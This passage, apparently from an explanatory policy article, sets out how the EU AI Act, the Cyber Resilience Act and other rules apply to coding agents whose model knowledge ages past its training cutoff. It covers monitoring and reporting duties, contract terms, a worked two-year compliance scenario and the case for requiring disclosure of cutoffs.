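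Accuracy depends on whether answers are right, so an agent that completes 90% of current tasks in one year and 78% in the next has become less accurate, even if its weights haven't changed. A provider could argue that fixed weights make a model perfectly consistent, but that argument is weak for the same reason. No court has decided the point, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. They must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. *Recital 155* gives timely corrective action as one purpose of this monitoring. A scheduled canary suite would serve that purpose well, though Article 72 doesn't prescribe any particular test.

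Deployers have narrower duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

These duties depend heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions omit the model's training cutoff, a deployer can follow them carefully and never check for outdated knowledge. Six months of logs is too little to compare this year's errors with last year's, so an operator who wants that comparison would need to keep the relevant records longer, as far as data-protection law allows.

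### New dates, and an exemption for unchanged systems

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed Articles 15 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields of use, and to 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products. It did not postpone Article 72, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But providers have little to monitor against until the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements themselves apply.

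The guidance and standards are still incomplete. Under the amended Act, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching requirement, but only one such standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

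Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption gives some providers a reason to keep an outdated model. A provider that sells a system in November 2027 can stay outside the rules if it never replaces the model, but installing a newer one might trigger all of them if the replacement counts as a significant change.

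### When a coding agent could be high-risk

An ordinary coding agent is usually not a high-risk system, because writing and testing software is not one of the Act's listed uses. A system can be high-risk because of its field of use, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration or access to essential services (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). It can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment.

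The agent's use can change the answer:

- A company that uses an agent's records to rate its programmers may be using AI to evaluate workers, which is a listed use. If the agent's provider never intended this, the company can itself become the provider in law.
- An agent that repairs the control software of a power grid while it is running could be a safety component of critical infrastructure.
- An agent that writes a program for screening job applicants is not high-risk for that reason. The screening program may be, if it uses AI, and its provider must then meet the accuracy rules whoever wrote the code.

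The European Union's July amendment narrowed the second possibility. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so one meant solely for automation or convenience doesn't qualify. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts, which is why the power-grid agent could be high-risk.

Open-source agents must still follow these rules if they are high-risk. The amended AI Act's exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't cover high-risk ones, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

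Article 4 still requires companies that use an ordinary coding agent to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, based in part on how they use the system. The amended article does not require any particular level of knowledge. These measures would sensibly include explaining that a model has a training cutoff and that the model's own answer about its cutoff is unreliable.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and agent-written code

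The Cyber Resilience Act covers most programs that companies sell in the EU for customers to install, as well as connected devices. It generally doesn't cover online services, unless a product needs the service to work. The duties fall mainly on the *manufacturer*, the company that markets the product under its own name.

The Act has no separate category for code written by AI, so code that an agent writes for a manufacturer is part of the product, like code from an employee. A package the agent adds, including an open-source one, is a third-party component, and the manufacturer must take due care that it doesn't weaken the product's security. The Act's recitals suggest checking whether the component receives regular security updates and whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it.

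From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. An agent may have no information about a flaw if the advisory came out after its model's cutoff, but the flaw is still publicly known, and the manufacturer could have looked it up. If the rule had already applied in October, a company that shipped a product with Next.js 16.0.0 the day after the critical fixes came out would have had trouble defending that choice, assuming attackers could exploit the flaws in that product.

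After the sale, the manufacturer must still keep a machine-readable list of the product's components, covering at least its direct dependencies, test the product regularly, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. The support period is at least five years, unless people will probably use the product for less time. A product released in December 2027 would normally need security fixes until December 2032. By then, the knowledge of a model with a June 2026 cutoff would be about six and a half years old. The manufacturer may switch models during that time, but no rule requires it to.

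The reporting rules already apply, including to products sold before December 2027. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

A high-risk AI system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's formal declaration covers it. This doesn't extend to accuracy, so an agent could be secure and still fail Article 15's accuracy rule because its knowledge is outdated.

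Manufacturers can also owe compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a defect injures someone or damages a consumer's property, and it arose because the manufacturer failed to supply a safety update within its control, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

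### Voluntary guidance and rules elsewhere

The American standards agency NIST addresses outdated knowledge most directly. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists ways in which AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. One is that training data can become outdated for the context in which a system is used. The framework recommends monitoring systems in use and planning for their repair, replacement and retirement. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) describes problems and gaps in current practice but sets no requirements.

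ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and auditors can certify companies against it. According to its guidance, a system's performance can change even if the system has stopped learning, because the data it receives changes. Certification shows that a company has a process for noticing such problems, but not that a particular agent's knowledge is current.

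The OpenSSF guide for AI code assistants, mentioned earlier, contains the most specific advice for coding agents, but no one has to follow it.

American and British rules on changes in AI performance mostly cover particular sectors. A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to monitor the performance of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI they base decisions on when those decisions seriously affect people. The Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers get advance approval for specified changes, such as retraining a model, which makes updates easier but does not require them. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects larger banks to monitor their models for deterioration. The government's voluntary code on AI cybersecurity (2025) covers AI systems more generally and recommends watching for gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security.

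Most of these sector rules don't cover ordinary coding agents, but a bank or device maker that uses one is still responsible for the resulting software. None of the rules limits how old an agent's knowledge can be.

### What a contract can add

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually gets no promise about its knowledge. Common licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT provide the model without any warranty. A company that buys a hosted agent can try to negotiate terms, for example:

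- The supplier states the declared cutoff of every model in the agent, and supplies recent results of dated tests on libraries that the buyer chooses.
- The supplier gives notice before changing a model, including when it redirects requests from a retired model to a newer one.
- Each vulnerable dependency has a deadline for repair, and the contract states who pays if the agent introduced it.

Contracts can also require businesses to follow outside standards. Businesses that handle card payments agree to follow the industry's security standard, PCI DSS, in their contracts with banks and card companies. The standard requires them to keep an inventory of the third-party components in their custom software and to install critical security patches within a month of release.

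A month can be too long. A project that took the full month to apply each of the Next.js security releases described earlier would have had a publicly known flaw for most of the period from late August to mid-November. A buyer who needs faster repairs should put a shorter deadline in the contract.

### Two years with a fixed open-weight model

Suppose a company sells an accounting program that customers in the EU install on their own computers. From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028, the company maintains the program with a coding agent that runs on the company's own servers. The agent uses one fixed open-weight model with an effective cutoff at the end of June 2026, so its knowledge age rises from 6 to 30 months.

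The agent is not part of the product, and writing accounting software is not a listed high-risk use, so Articles 15, 26 and 72 of the AI Act don't apply. Most of the company's duties come from the Cyber Resilience Act. The table applies if the company releases a new or substantially changed version after 11 December 2027, which brings the product under all of that Act's rules.

| | Required | Good practice only |
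|---|---|---|
| Record | a security risk assessment, technical documentation, a component list and the end of the support period (all from 11 December 2027) | the model's declared and effective cutoffs, the harness version, and which changes the agent wrote |
| Check | each third-party component, with due care; known exploitable vulnerabilities before release; regular security tests (all from 11 December 2027) | canary tasks, version hooks and a review date based on knowledge age |
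| Report | exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities and affected users (already required); flaws in a component to its maintainer (from 11 December 2027) | the agent's model and knowledge age, to customers |
| Train | support for staff understanding of AI (already required) | a specific lesson on cutoffs and outdated code |

The columns aren't entirely separate. The risk assessment has to inform the product's development and maintenance, and an agent that tends to choose vulnerable versions is a risk to both. A careful assessor would therefore include the age of the agent's knowledge, although the Act never mentions it. The company must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the product goes on the market, or for the support period if that is longer.

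Suppose that in February 2028 the agent adds a package version from memory. The version has a flaw published after the model's cutoff, and nobody checks the version before release. At 9:00 on 6 March, the company learns that attackers are using the flaw against its customers. The early warning is due by 9:00 on 7 March and the fuller notification by 9:00 on 9 March. If a fix is ready on 13 March, the final report is due by 27 March.

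The authorities will want to know about the flaw and its remedy. No general rule requires the company to tell them the model's cutoff, but the company needs that information to prevent a repeat. Checking the registry and an advisory database before release would have prevented this incident, even with a 20-month-old model.

The company's duties could change if it uses the agent differently. If managers began using the agent to rate programmers in January 2028, that use could be high-risk. The company would then have to inform the workers and their representatives, assign competent people to oversee the agent, and keep its logs. The company might also take on the provider's duties, including ensuring accuracy and carrying out post-market monitoring.

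### Should the law require disclosure or testing of knowledge age?

The case for disclosure is strong because developers already have most of the information, while outsiders must estimate it by running tests. A small company may be unable to discover a gap like the ten-month one found for GPT-OSS-120B. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that companies building on a model need to understand it and its capabilities well, so its documentation should be kept up to date. Disclosing the training cutoff would serve that purpose better than several items now on the list, such as the number of parameters.

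The main objection is that one date can mislead. A model's knowledge can end at different times for different subjects, and a developer could make its date look more recent by adding a little new text. Giving both the date broad data collection ended and the date of the latest addition would reduce this problem. Anthropic already publishes two dates for each model, so this is practical. The Commission could add a field to its template with little extra work for developers.

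A duty to test is harder to justify. A developer can't test every library its customers use, and an average over popular ones is a poor guide to a project that depends on an obscure package. The age of a model's knowledge is also only loosely related to harm, because an older model with current documentation and a version check may produce safer code than a newer model without them. A rule about the finished product, such as the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities, addresses the harm directly and lets the company choose how to prevent it.

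More duties would also meet political resistance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendment mostly provided more time. That is a reason to be cautious about a new testing regime, but a weaker reason to oppose adding one date to an existing form.

The Commission could address outdated knowledge in high-risk systems without new legislation. It could use its monitoring guidance, due in September 2027, to tell providers to test a fixed model against current conditions as well as the data they used before release. That would also settle the argument about unchanged weights.
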